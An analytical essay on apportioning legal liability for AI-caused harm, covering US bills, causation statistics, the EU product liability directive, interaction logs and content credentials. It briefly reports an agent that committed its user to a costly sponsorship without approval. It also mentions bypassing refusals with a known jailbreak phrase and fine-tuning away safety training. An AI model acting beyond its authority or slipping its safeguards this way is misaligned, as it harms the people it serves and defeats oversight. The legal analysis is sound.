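- the change was the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause direct and foreseeable enough for the law to count

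The party that made the change then becomes the manufacturer for that harm. Routine fine-tuning, writing instructions for the model and connecting it to outside documents do not count as substantial alterations. A modification also does not count if the developer knew, or should have known, that releasing the model would make it possible.

Training a general model on medical texts is routine, so the developer in the pharmacy example would almost certainly remain a manufacturer. It would have a better chance of avoiding that status if the software firm had secretly trained the assistant to recommend a sponsor's drugs regardless of the danger. Even then, the developer would need the software firm's files to prove it. If the files are missing and nobody can tell which company's work caused the bad answer, the developer loses because it carries the burden of proof.

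Other parties can be liable alongside the developer, even though it is the manufacturer. Once a court finds the model defective, any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the damage is jointly and severally liable, but only "to the extent" that its conduct was such a cause. A defendant could argue that those words limit its liability to its own share of the damage, which would defeat most of the purpose of joint and several liability. The words more likely mean that each defendant's conduct must have been a cause, because separate clauses cover how the defendants divide the damages afterwards.

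The court divides liability by considering how much each defendant contributed to the harm, how much its decisions contributed to the defect, what information it had about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the injury. The developer's share will usually rise because of the information it had, while the deployer's will usually rise because its actions were closer to the injury. The bill doesn't assign weights to these factors, so two judges could divide liability quite differently on the same facts.

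The developer must also keep records for at least six years after releasing or deploying a model. These include logs of the model's behaviour, safety test results, incident reports and evidence of who had authority to override it or shut it down. If the developer cannot produce relevant records, the court may assume against it on that point. This is a sensible way to deal with developers that save money by skipping safeguards when no claimant can prove they were missing. But the duty binds only frontier developers. If the software firm is just a distributor, it can delete the medical texts the day after the injury without breaching this clause, even though they may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

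No state has to adopt the bill, and Congress could block parts of it. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a federal duty of care for AI developers that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

### The AI LEAD Act's division

The *AI LEAD Act*, the U.S. Senate bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, covers almost any AI system, with no computing-power threshold. It protects ordinary deployers much more than the institute's bill does. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, contrary to its intended use, and that misuse proximately causes the harm. The pharmacy chain did neither, so a court would dismiss it from the case as long as the developer was in court and able to pay.

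If the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account, the deployer can be as liable as the developer would have been. The deployer may then try to recover the money from the developer, though that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. This rule gives the customer a solvent defendant and gives companies in the supply chain a reason to check who built the systems they buy.

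The AI LEAD Act also treats alterations differently. It defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change by a deployer that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that changes the system's purpose, function, design or use. Such a modification excuses the developer only from strict liability for a defect, and only for harm "solely caused" by the modification. Suppose the sponsor's secret training produced the dangerous answer, but the original model lacked a basic safety filter that would have caught it. Under the institute's bill, the developer could argue that the alteration was the proximate cause. Under the AI LEAD Act, that defence fails because the missing filter was also a cause.

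The protection for deployers depends on what counts as the intended use, which the developer partly controls. A developer could list only a few narrow uses in its documents, leaving a customer who does anything else open to an accusation of misuse. If the developer specifies no uses, the Act bases the intended use on how and to whom the developer marketed the system, but it doesn't clearly address an unrealistically short list. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* has the same weakness because it offers extra protection to deployers that stay within a product's terms of use. It would avoid the problem for small businesses by exempting them.

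Congress has done little with the AI LEAD Act. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the last action in BillTrack50's record. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King became cosponsors in March 2026, but PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page lists the bill only as introduced, with no recorded votes.

### One injury and three firms

Suppose a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. A second firm fine-tunes them, a third deploys the result, and someone suffers a $10m injury. A court finds all three responsible and assigns 50% to the developer, 30% to the second firm and 20% to the deployer. If all three can pay, they end up paying $5m, $3m and $2m under either rule.

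Suppose the second firm is bankrupt and pays nothing. Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the victim collects $5m from the developer and $2m from the deployer but does not recover the other $3m. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $10m from either solvent firm. That firm can then claim contribution, which means recovering the other solvent firm's share from it. The table shows the final position in millions of dollars.

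| Rule | Victim receives | Developer bears | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Joint and several, victim collects from the developer | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Joint and several, victim collects from the deployer | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Joint and several, missing share split in proportion | 10 | 7.14 | 2.86 |

In the third row, a company with 20% of the responsibility bears half the loss because the victim happened to sue it. The last row avoids this by splitting the missing $3m between the solvent companies 5:2, in proportion to their own shares. The institute's bill allows contribution but does not specify who absorbs a bankrupt company's share, so the result would depend on each state's existing law.

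The U.S. Senate bill is harder to apply. It makes each party jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Under a literal reading, the victim recovers $7m, the same as under several liability. The bill's definition of design includes fine-tuning, so the second firm probably counts as a developer too. If the deployer's 20% comes from misuse that makes it liable under the bill, a court could require the deployer to pay the bankrupt firm's $3m on top of its own $2m.

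Someone has to cover the $3m. The victim had no say in the second firm's finances, but the deployer chose the firm as a supplier and could have asked for proof of insurance. A developer that sells access through contracts can likewise choose its customers and ask them for proof. The developer here released its weights to everyone and may never have heard of the second firm, so the $8m in the second row looks harsh, although the developer chose to give up control over who adapts the model.

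### Hilbert's five layers

The shares of 50, 30 and 20% were only assumptions. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes a method for finding them. His premise is that every machine learning system starts from a goal that some person chose, and that people make further deliberate choices all the way to the final output. He sorts these choices into five layers:

- Layer 0: investors and developers choose the objective that training will optimise.
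- Layer 1: the developer chooses the data and the model's architecture, and shapes its behaviour through feedback.
- Layer 2: the provider or deployer chooses the audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards.
- Layer 3: the user writes the prompts.
- Layer 4: users and operators watch for signs of failure after deployment and correct them.

At each layer the court asks whether the choice belongs to this party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of responsibility the party bears. The share grows with how specifically the party intended the output and with what it knew or should have known. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. Unlike a maker of loaded dice, a maker of fair dice doesn't know which number will come up, but it chose the odds and can be at fault if it knew that a rare run of numbers would hurt someone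 and gave no warning.

Hilbert's framework is a good rebuttal to the claim that nobody is responsible for an output that nobody chose, but it is less useful for dividing liability among companies. He gives no formula for turning layers into percentages, and he acknowledges that a claimant will struggle to prove each company's contribution when one supplies data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. He suggests borrowing from American toxic-waste cleanup law, under which, he says, each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. His table of layers also has no separate place for a modifier, such as the second firm in the $10m example, which did Layer 1 work on a model whose original Layer 1 belonged to someone else.

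Basing shares on specific intent can also conflict with the cheapest-avoider rule. In the pharmacy example, the software firm and the chain both meant the model to give drug advice, while the developer had no such purpose, so specific intent suggests larger shares for the two smaller companies. But if 100 chains use the model, the developer can prevent the harm for less than half what the chains would spend. Hilbert would still hold the developer liable for foreseeable kinds of harm, though it is unclear how much that would add to its share. He discloses that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, so he has some professional stake in how courts approach these questions.

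Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that this kind of tracing can work, because an agent interprets its instructions, adapts its plan and responds to its user until nobody can reliably separate the human contribution from the machine's. They would replace causal tracing with strict or no-fault schemes covering a whole enterprise or sector. Their argument is mainly about separating people from machines, though, and a court dividing liability among companies has an easier task. It needs to know who selected the medical texts and who turned off the filter, and ordinary business records can show that. The objection is more serious where two companies trained the same weights in succession and either one's training could have caused the faulty behaviour.

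### When a criminal uses the model

A developer whose model helps someone commit a crime will argue that the criminal's act broke the chain of responsibility. American courts call such an act a superseding cause, and it can end the liability of everyone whose conduct came before it. A crime usually doesn't have this effect if it was among the risks that made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a hotel that never repairs its broken door locks cannot blame a burglary entirely on the burglar, because the risk of burglary is what made it careless to leave the locks broken.

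Suppose a poisoner asks a model to explain how the liver breaks down drugs. The explanation is in any textbook, and the developer had no reason to withhold it, so the poisoner's decision probably breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. Suppose instead that the model refuses to plan poisonings unless the user adds a well-known phrase, and the developer has known about the phrase for months without fixing the problem. The safeguard existed to prevent this misuse, so the developer has a much weaker argument that the poisoner's decision breaks the chain.

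Both bills follow this approach. The U.S. Senate bill covers products that are unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse them "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and the institute's bill directs courts to consider whether safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable attempts to get round them. Hilbert would ask whether the user's instructions dominated the output and whether the user defeated reasonable safeguards. If so, responsibility could shift towards the user, but the company remains liable where its safeguards were inadequate.

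Courts have not yet settled who is liable when an AI model contributes to harm. One early test may be a lawsuit described in DT Next's *Product liability*. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University claims that the suspect used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. The allegation is unproven, and a court would also have to decide whether ChatGPT's answers made any difference.

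If the chain of causation does hold, joint and several liability can be very expensive for the developer. Suppose a criminal with no money is 80% responsible for a $10m injury and the developer 20%. The developer pays $2m under several liability, but may pay the full $10m under joint and several liability. The institute's bill could produce this result because its definition of a deployer includes people who use a model for their own purposes. The developer's main protection is that a court must first find the model defective, and the fact that a criminal misused it successfully does not prove that.

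### Contracts that pass the risk on

Companies in the value chain often divide liability by contract before anyone is hurt. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. Such terms can limit what the customer may claim from the provider, and may also include an indemnity, the customer's promise to reimburse the provider for claims from other people.

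A contract between two companies does not bind an injured outsider, so the victim in the $10m example could still sue the developer. But suppose the deployer had bought access to the model under a contract that promised the developer a full indemnity. The developer would pay its $5m and then recover it from the deployer, which would bear $7m, not counting the bankrupt firm's share. As long as the deployer could afford to pay, the developer would have little reason to spend money on preventing the next injury.

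The institute's bill would void any indemnity that a company in the value chain gives a frontier developer for liability under the bill. It would also void contract terms and user agreements that waive or limit claims under the bill, or that set in advance where people must bring them. The U.S. Senate bill would prohibit developers from "unreasonably" limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. It doesn't mention indemnities for developers, so a developer could argue that an indemnity does not limit its liability, because the victim still gets paid.

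Letting companies bargain over who carries the risk has some merit. A bank with its own engineers might accept more of it in return for a lower price and the freedom to configure the model, and may be better than the developer at preventing harm in its own business. But the institute's concern is about customers with little ability to test the model, and a corner shop that clicks "accept" has not negotiated its terms. If the indemnity were void, the developer could still claim contribution from a reckless bank for the bank's share. Customers would probably pay higher prices as a result, which is roughly the intended effect of making the developer carry the risk.

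### Open weights

Open-weight developers have no customer contracts of this kind, and they often cannot find the person who altered their model. Technical tests can sometimes show which model another came from, but not who changed it. The institute's exception for substantial alterations would seldom help these developers. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safety training is a familiar technique, and the bill lists it among the things developers should guard against and test for. A developer that publishes its weights should know that somebody will try it, so the alteration is foreseeable and the developer remains the manufacturer. The institute's catastrophic harm bill limits its open-weight rule to five years after release, but the product liability bill has no such limit.

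The case for holding the original developer liable is that it cannot recall copies after release, so release is its last chance to prevent the harm, and that a victim may find nobody else to sue. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how a group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compares AI systems to animals, according to how risky they are and whether anyone can answer for them. A low-risk open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified is like a fox, which medieval English law largely tolerated although nobody owned it. The same law treated wolves as dangerous and beyond control, and people set out to eliminate them. By this comparison, the case for holding the original developer liable is much stronger for a model that could help attack a power grid than for one that gives bad coding advice.

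The argument against holding open-weight developers liable for strangers' modifications is that it could end open release altogether. These developers earn little from downloads and cannot make the people who download their models buy insurance. Under joint and several liability, they would pay the share owed by anonymous modifiers who never appear in court. A very large company might absorb the cost or stop publishing weights, but a university could only stop publishing. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that special laws for new technologies tend to entrench established companies and suppress experimentation. A liability rule that only the largest developers could survive would be an example. Hilbert adds that open models can be useful when closed ones refuse to help on safety grounds, even though recent audits found open models less safe.

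His solution is for open-weight developers to give adequate warnings, which could move responsibility to the people who deploy and use the model. That is fair to a business that reads the warning and ignores it, but it doesn't help a bystander, who never saw the warning and may be unable to find whoever did. A negligence rule would be less drastic than either extreme, because liability would depend on how much danger the release added. If equally capable weights were already available to download, another copy would add little, and the developer could reasonably publish. A developer that is the first to release a model with a new and dangerous ability should have to show that it tested what the model could do with its safeguards removed.

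## Proving that an AI system caused the harm

A claimant must show that an AI system caused a loss before a court can divide that loss among several companies. The pharmacy customer has to prove that the assistant gave her the answer, that a defect or someone's carelessness caused it, and that she would not have gone to hospital without that answer. Different people hold the evidence for each of these facts.

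### Who holds the evidence

The customer may have a screenshot of the answer, and the pharmacy chain may have stored the conversation. The software firm can look up which model it used at the time if it kept logs. An agent's actions are harder to prove, because the person it harms may see only the result, such as an empty folder or an unfamiliar payment. Whoever ran the agent has a record of what it did, and so do the services it used.

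Most evidence of a defect or carelessness is in the companies' files: the developer's test results, the software firm's medical texts and the chain's settings. Without those files, the customer's lawyers could still put her question to the assistant 1,000 times. If it approved the dangerous combination 300 times, a court would probably take the defect seriously. But this works only while the same version is running, and developers often replace their models within months.

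Suppose a software firm carelessly left out a warning to ask a pharmacist, and a user was injured after following its assistant's answer. Whether the warning would have prevented her injury depends largely on her own behaviour. If she ignores all such warnings, the assistant's answer still led to her injury, but the missing warning did not. The evidence is in her medical records, her habits and what her doctor had told her. When a criminal has used a model, the equivalent evidence is what he already knew and where else he could have found help, and he is unlikely to volunteer it.

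National borders add to these difficulties. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. An injured user has a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but the law on the American company's responsibility is unsettled, and the local court probably cannot compel that company to hand over its training records.

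### When a model only raises the odds

Sometimes a claimant cannot prove causation even with complete evidence. Suppose 1,000 people attempt the same kind of attack, and using a model raises their success rate from 4% to 5%. Of the 50 successful attacks, 40 would have succeeded without the model. The model accounts for the other 10, or 20% of the successful attacks.

If an attacker's chance of success is *p*₀ without the model and *p*₁ with it, the model accounts for (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ of the successes, assuming that it never causes an attack to fail that would have succeeded without it. Civil courts ordinarily require a victim to prove that the model more likely than not caused her loss. If these probabilities are her only evidence, she can prove this only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. An increase from 2% to 5% is enough, because the model then accounts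 for 60% of the successes, but an increase from 4% to 5% is not.

Under proportionate liability, the developer would pay each victim a share of her loss equal to the probability that the model caused it. The table compares the two rules for 1,000 attempts, assuming that each success causes $10m of harm, that the developer is liable if causation is proved, and that the attackers have no money.

| | Chance rises from 4% to 5% | Chance rises from 2% to 5% |
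|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 50 | 50 |
| Attacks that needed the model | 10 | 30 |
| Harm the model added | $100m | $300m |
| Developer pays under "more likely than not" | $0 | $500m |
| Developer pays under proportionate liability | $100m ($2m per victim) | $300m ($6m per victim) |

Proportionate liability makes the developer pay for exactly the harm it added, whereas the ordinary rule makes it pay nothing in one case and $200m too much in the other. The ordinary rule also distorts the value of precautions. If a safeguard reduced the attackers' chance of success from 5% to 4%, and their chance without the model was 2%, the model would account for exactly half of the successful attacks. The rule requires more than half, so the developer's liability would fall from $500m to nothing, even though 20 of the 40 remaining successful attacks would have failed without its model.

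Victims may object to proportionate liability. In the 4% to 5% case, ten people lost $10m each because of the model and receive $2m each, while forty others receive $2m each for attacks that would have happened anyway. Nobody can tell which group a given victim belongs to. This is a reasonable tradeoff for better incentives, but it departs from the principle that a defendant compensates the people it injured.

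The result also depends on what the court compares the model with. In a negligence claim, the court asks what would have happened if the developer had been careful, so it compares the model with the same model plus the missing safeguard. If that safeguard would have cut the attackers' chance of success only from 5% to 4.5%, leaving it out accounts for 10% of the successful attacks, even if the model as a whole accounts for 60%. A developer may also argue that a rival's model would have given the attacker the same help. If courts accepted this argument, every developer could use it and none would pay damages.

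Counting only the chance of success per attempt can understate a model's role. If the model that raised that chance from 4% to 5% also led twice as many people to try, increasing attempts from 1,000 to 2,000, successes would rise from 40 to 100. The model would then account for 60% of the 100 successes.

Percentages matter less when there is good evidence about the individual attacker. A chat record might show that he was stuck for weeks until the model corrected his mistake, which would support a finding of causation even if the model helps most attackers very little. It might also show that he asked only for information he could have found in a textbook.

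### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers call the improvement a model gives its user "uplift". The best public experiment on uplift in laboratory biology is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

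The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with access to the models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so access to the models might have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

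In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. If that difference is real, the models account for about 20% of the successes, the same as in the 4% to 5% example. Hong and colleagues also analyzed all the tasks together and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, which would mean they accounted for about 30% of successes. But the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and a claimant needs a ratio above 2, so the true value could be high enough for her to win or too low.

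A larger trial would narrow the range. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 4% to 5%, and about 460 in each group for an increase from 2% to 5%.

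Courts could instead ask experts for an estimate, but the trial is a reason to be careful with those estimates too. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them would complete the central tasks. By those figures, the models would account for 56% of the successes among people who had them, and a claimant would have won.

The trial may also have missed some of the models' help. People with access to them were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and might have finished more often with more time. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. The results also do not transfer easily to newer models. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results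 to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. A court hearing a case about a 2026 model would have no comparable trial of that model.

### The European Union's new product liability directive

Statistical uncertainty of this kind is hard for legislatures to remove, but they can do more when the defendant holds the evidence. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law on defective products, is meant to help in such cases. A claimant under the directive must prove a defect, her damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness.

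The directive counts software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) says this includes software used over the internet, and DataGuidance's *EU* cites an introductory passage in the directive under which developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers. In the pharmacy example, the software firm would be the assistant's manufacturer, and the developer could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, the model. The customer could claim her whole loss from either. Neither could use a contract term to avoid paying her, and a criminal's contribution to the harm would not reduce what they owed.

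A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, cybersecurity requirements and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. A customer can expect more caution about drugs from a pharmacy's assistant than from a chatbot that writes poems, even if both run on the same model. Releasing a better model does not by itself make the older one defective.

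Only natural persons can claim, although an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over her claim. The directive covers these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally

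A claimant who suffers one of these kinds of damage can also recover the financial losses that result from it, such as wages lost while in hospital. The directive does not cover purely financial losses. A family can claim if a household AI agent deletes their photographs, but probably not if it sends their savings to a fraudster. A company has no claim under the directive if an agent destroys its customer database.

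Free and open-source software is exempt when someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. This exemption covers hobbyists and probably many university projects. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its paid services has a weaker case for exemption, because the directive treats free supply in the course of a commercial activity as supply to the market.

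### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, once the customer has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when it consists of a large volume of test results.

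Article 10 requires the court to presume, unless the defendant proves otherwise, that the product was defective if the defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use. The malfunction rule resembles the one Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind.

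If the court found that approving a well-known dangerous combination of drugs was an obvious malfunction, it would presume a defect. It would also presume causation, because poisoning is the typical result of such advice. The developer and the software firm could rebut these presumptions, for example by proving that the customer had taken the drugs before she asked.

Another presumption covers cases that are excessively difficult to prove, particularly for technical or scientific reasons. The claimant still has to show that the defect or the causal link is "likely", a word the directive does not define. This presumption could help claimants a lot in Germany and some other member states, where judges ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact. It would help less in a country where claimants already win by showing that their version is more likely than not.

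This does little for the victims in the 4% to 5% example, because the model probably did not cause any particular attack and more disclosure would only confirm the figure. The directive helps most when the facts support the claimant but she has no access to them.

The directive also leaves a gap when nobody kept records. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never recorded which model answered the customer can argue that it has nothing to disclose and therefore has not failed to disclose anything. The directive imposes no general duty to keep records. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill avoids this problem by requiring frontier developers to keep them.

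One rule does encourage companies to know who supplied them. If the customer cannot identify a manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to answer within a month becomes liable itself. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative, though an importer may not have any of the developer's internal tests to disclose.

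### Updates and undiscoverable defects

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Article 11 removes this defence when the cause is software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the product was still under the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers therefore remains responsible for a dangerous update it makes in March to a model it released in January.

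This definition is harder to apply to open weights. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and courts will have to decide whether that is enough to count as supplying an update. A firm that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer, unless it proves that the defect lay in a part it had not affected. This may be nearly impossible to prove after fine-tuning, which can change behaviour throughout a model.

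The manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the product was released or while the manufacturer still controlled it. Member states can remove this defence under certain conditions. Where it remains, the directive gives developers less reason to look for unknown dangers than Weil's version of strict liability would. But the defence depends on the objective state of knowledge rather than the company's own, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying it never ran a test that existing science had made possible.

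A claimant must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury took a long time to appear.

The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December". Because the old law covers only products that reached the market before 9 December, neither law would have covered a product launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December, but the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the original one.

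Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and claimants will sue under that law. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Northern Ireland has to meet the same deadline, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, but the directive does not apply in the rest of the United Kingdom.

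### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims. The product directive leaves those claims to national law. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

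On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament debated whether to bring such rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. The parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen were on both sides.

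Van Sparrentak's comparison gives her argument less support than she wants, because the new product directive already applies much the same rules to a defective AI system as to a defective charger. Her point about testing is stronger. The directive exempts a manufacturer that neither marketed the product nor put it into service, and a developer could argue that this exemption covers harm caused by a model during an internal test. Kokalari's reply does not fill that gap, because the AI Act sets safety duties that authorities can enforce but does not create a general right to compensation.

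### Italy and the United Kingdom

Italy's Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, sets the country's own rules on proof. It does not create strict liability, according to Mondaq. It lets a court order disclosure of an AI system's logs, technical documents, risk management records and information about human oversight. The claimant must first show that her claim is plausible, including the link between the system's output and the damage. These rules apply to claims in contract as well as tort, so they can help a business that the EU's product liability directive would not cover.

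If a defendant refuses without good reason to hand over documents that the AI Act requires, the court can treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. Someone who is not a party to the case faces only a penalty of €1,500 to €10,000. In the pharmacy example, if the customer sues only the chain, the developer can pay this small penalty and keep its records secret, so she has good reason to sue the developer as well.

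The decree also presumes causation when the damage results from a breach of the AI Act, although the defendant can rebut the presumption. The presumption will have limited use at first, because the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A company that complied with the Act can still be liable. A company must give claimants details of its liability insurance within 30 days of a request, and claimants can sue the insurer directly up to the policy limit.

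The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, opened a consultation on product liability on 8 October 2026. It proposes to count software and AI systems as products and asks whether AI models should count too, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). The consultation closes on 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

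Its most original proposal is for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. According to Mondaq, the defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or rebut a presumption that the product was defective. For a $10m injury, accepting would cost about $5m, while fighting would cost $10m if the defendant lost and nothing if it won. A defendant that wanted to minimise its expected payment would therefore fight only if it thought it was more likely than not to win.

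This choice makes fairly good use of what the company knows. A developer with good test results would produce them, and one with bad results would probably accept paying half the damages. The drawback is that the company most certain of its own fault pays less than it should, unless the court adjusts the percentage. The choice also addresses only whether the system was defective, so a victim who cannot show that the defect caused her harm would still lose the case.

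### Interaction logs as the main evidence

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes building liability for AI agents around their logs. The log would be a complete, timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's outputs and reasoning steps, the tools it used and the changes it made. Yao would have courts use it to find the point at which the agent left the task its user had authorised. Four questions guide the search:

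- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or tool uses connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible or legally significant one, without asking for confirmation?

One of Yao's examples comes from a *New York Times* report about a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The log would connect the sponsorship to his goal and show whether he had approved the expense. If he had not, Yao would consider making the developer or deployer liable for letting the agent commit him without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. If he had knowingly given it general authority to make payments, he would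 bear some of the responsibility.

If the log shows no connection between the user's goal and the harmful step, Yao treats the agent as having abandoned the task. The user would then owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect. This rule is demanding for developers and gives users a reason to keep their instructions vague. Yao partly addresses that incentive by holding users responsible for autonomy they knowingly grant.

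The company that keeps the log is often the one most likely to be sued, which is an obvious weakness. Yao suggests standard formats and tamper-evident storage. If the log is missing or suspiciously incomplete, a court could treat that as evidence of a defective design, or require the company to disprove the claim. This would close the gap in the EU directive, because a company would gain nothing by never keeping records.

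A log is strong evidence of what an agent did and whether anyone approved it. It is weaker evidence of why a model produced a particular answer, since the reasoning a model writes down may not match how it actually reached the answer. It gives only hints about what would have happened without the model, such as failed attempts that the user mentioned. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on his own computer, he controls the only log and can delete it. The developer never had that log, so there is no basis for holding its absence against them.

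Complete logs also threaten privacy. The pharmacy customer's conversation contains details of her health, and the logs of an agent that manages someone's email will include messages from people who never agreed to use it. A company might have to keep a log for years for it to be useful in court, and during that time hackers could steal it and other litigants or the police could demand it. EU data protection law, which the product directive leaves in force, generally forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it, and the possibility that any one conversation will lead to a lawsuit is a poor reason to keep all of them for ten years.

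The log is supposed to help the customer, but the developer can also use it against her. Article 9 of the directive also lets a defendant seek evidence from the claimant, so the developer might ask for her other conversations to show that she already knew about the danger. The proportionality requirement should limit such requests, but she may have to argue about her medical history to bring a claim at all.

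Companies could reduce the problem by keeping detailed logs only for risky actions, such as payments and deletions, and erasing ordinary conversations sooner. They could also leave the full record with the user and keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The pharmacy customer could then produce her conversation and prove it was genuine. This would do little for a stranger harmed by an agent, because the user she wanted to sue would have the full record.

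## Marking what AI systems produce

A mark travels with an AI system's output, so someone who receives a fake video or a dubious article can have it checked without knowing who made it. Developers mark outputs with content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file, and watermarks, which are patterns in the content itself. They can also search their logs for a disputed output, but a log helps only people who can get access to it.

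### Content credentials

Content credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Both camera manufacturers and AI developers use it. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the software or device that creates a file also creates the record. For example, if someone asks an image generator that uses the standard for a picture of a flooded power station, the generator creates both the picture and its record.

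1. The generator writes assertions, which are statements about the image, such as that an AI model made it.
2. It gathers the assertions into a claim and ties the claim to this particular image.
3. It signs the claim with the company's secret key.
4. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a unit called a manifest, which it stores with the image.

A journalist who receives the picture can open it in a program that reads these records. Following C2PA's order of checks, the program finds the latest manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the signer's credentials have been revoked. It then checks the assertions, any earlier files that went into the picture, and whether the picture still matches its record. C2PA (2025) describes two lists for deciding whom to trust, one of signers and one of time-stamp services. A trusted time-stamp shows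 that the company's credentials were valid when it signed, so a court can still check the signature years later.

If every check succeeds, the journalist knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it or the picture since. But C2PA points out that the credentials don't show whether the statements in the record are true. A trusted company could sign a false description, and it would pass every check.

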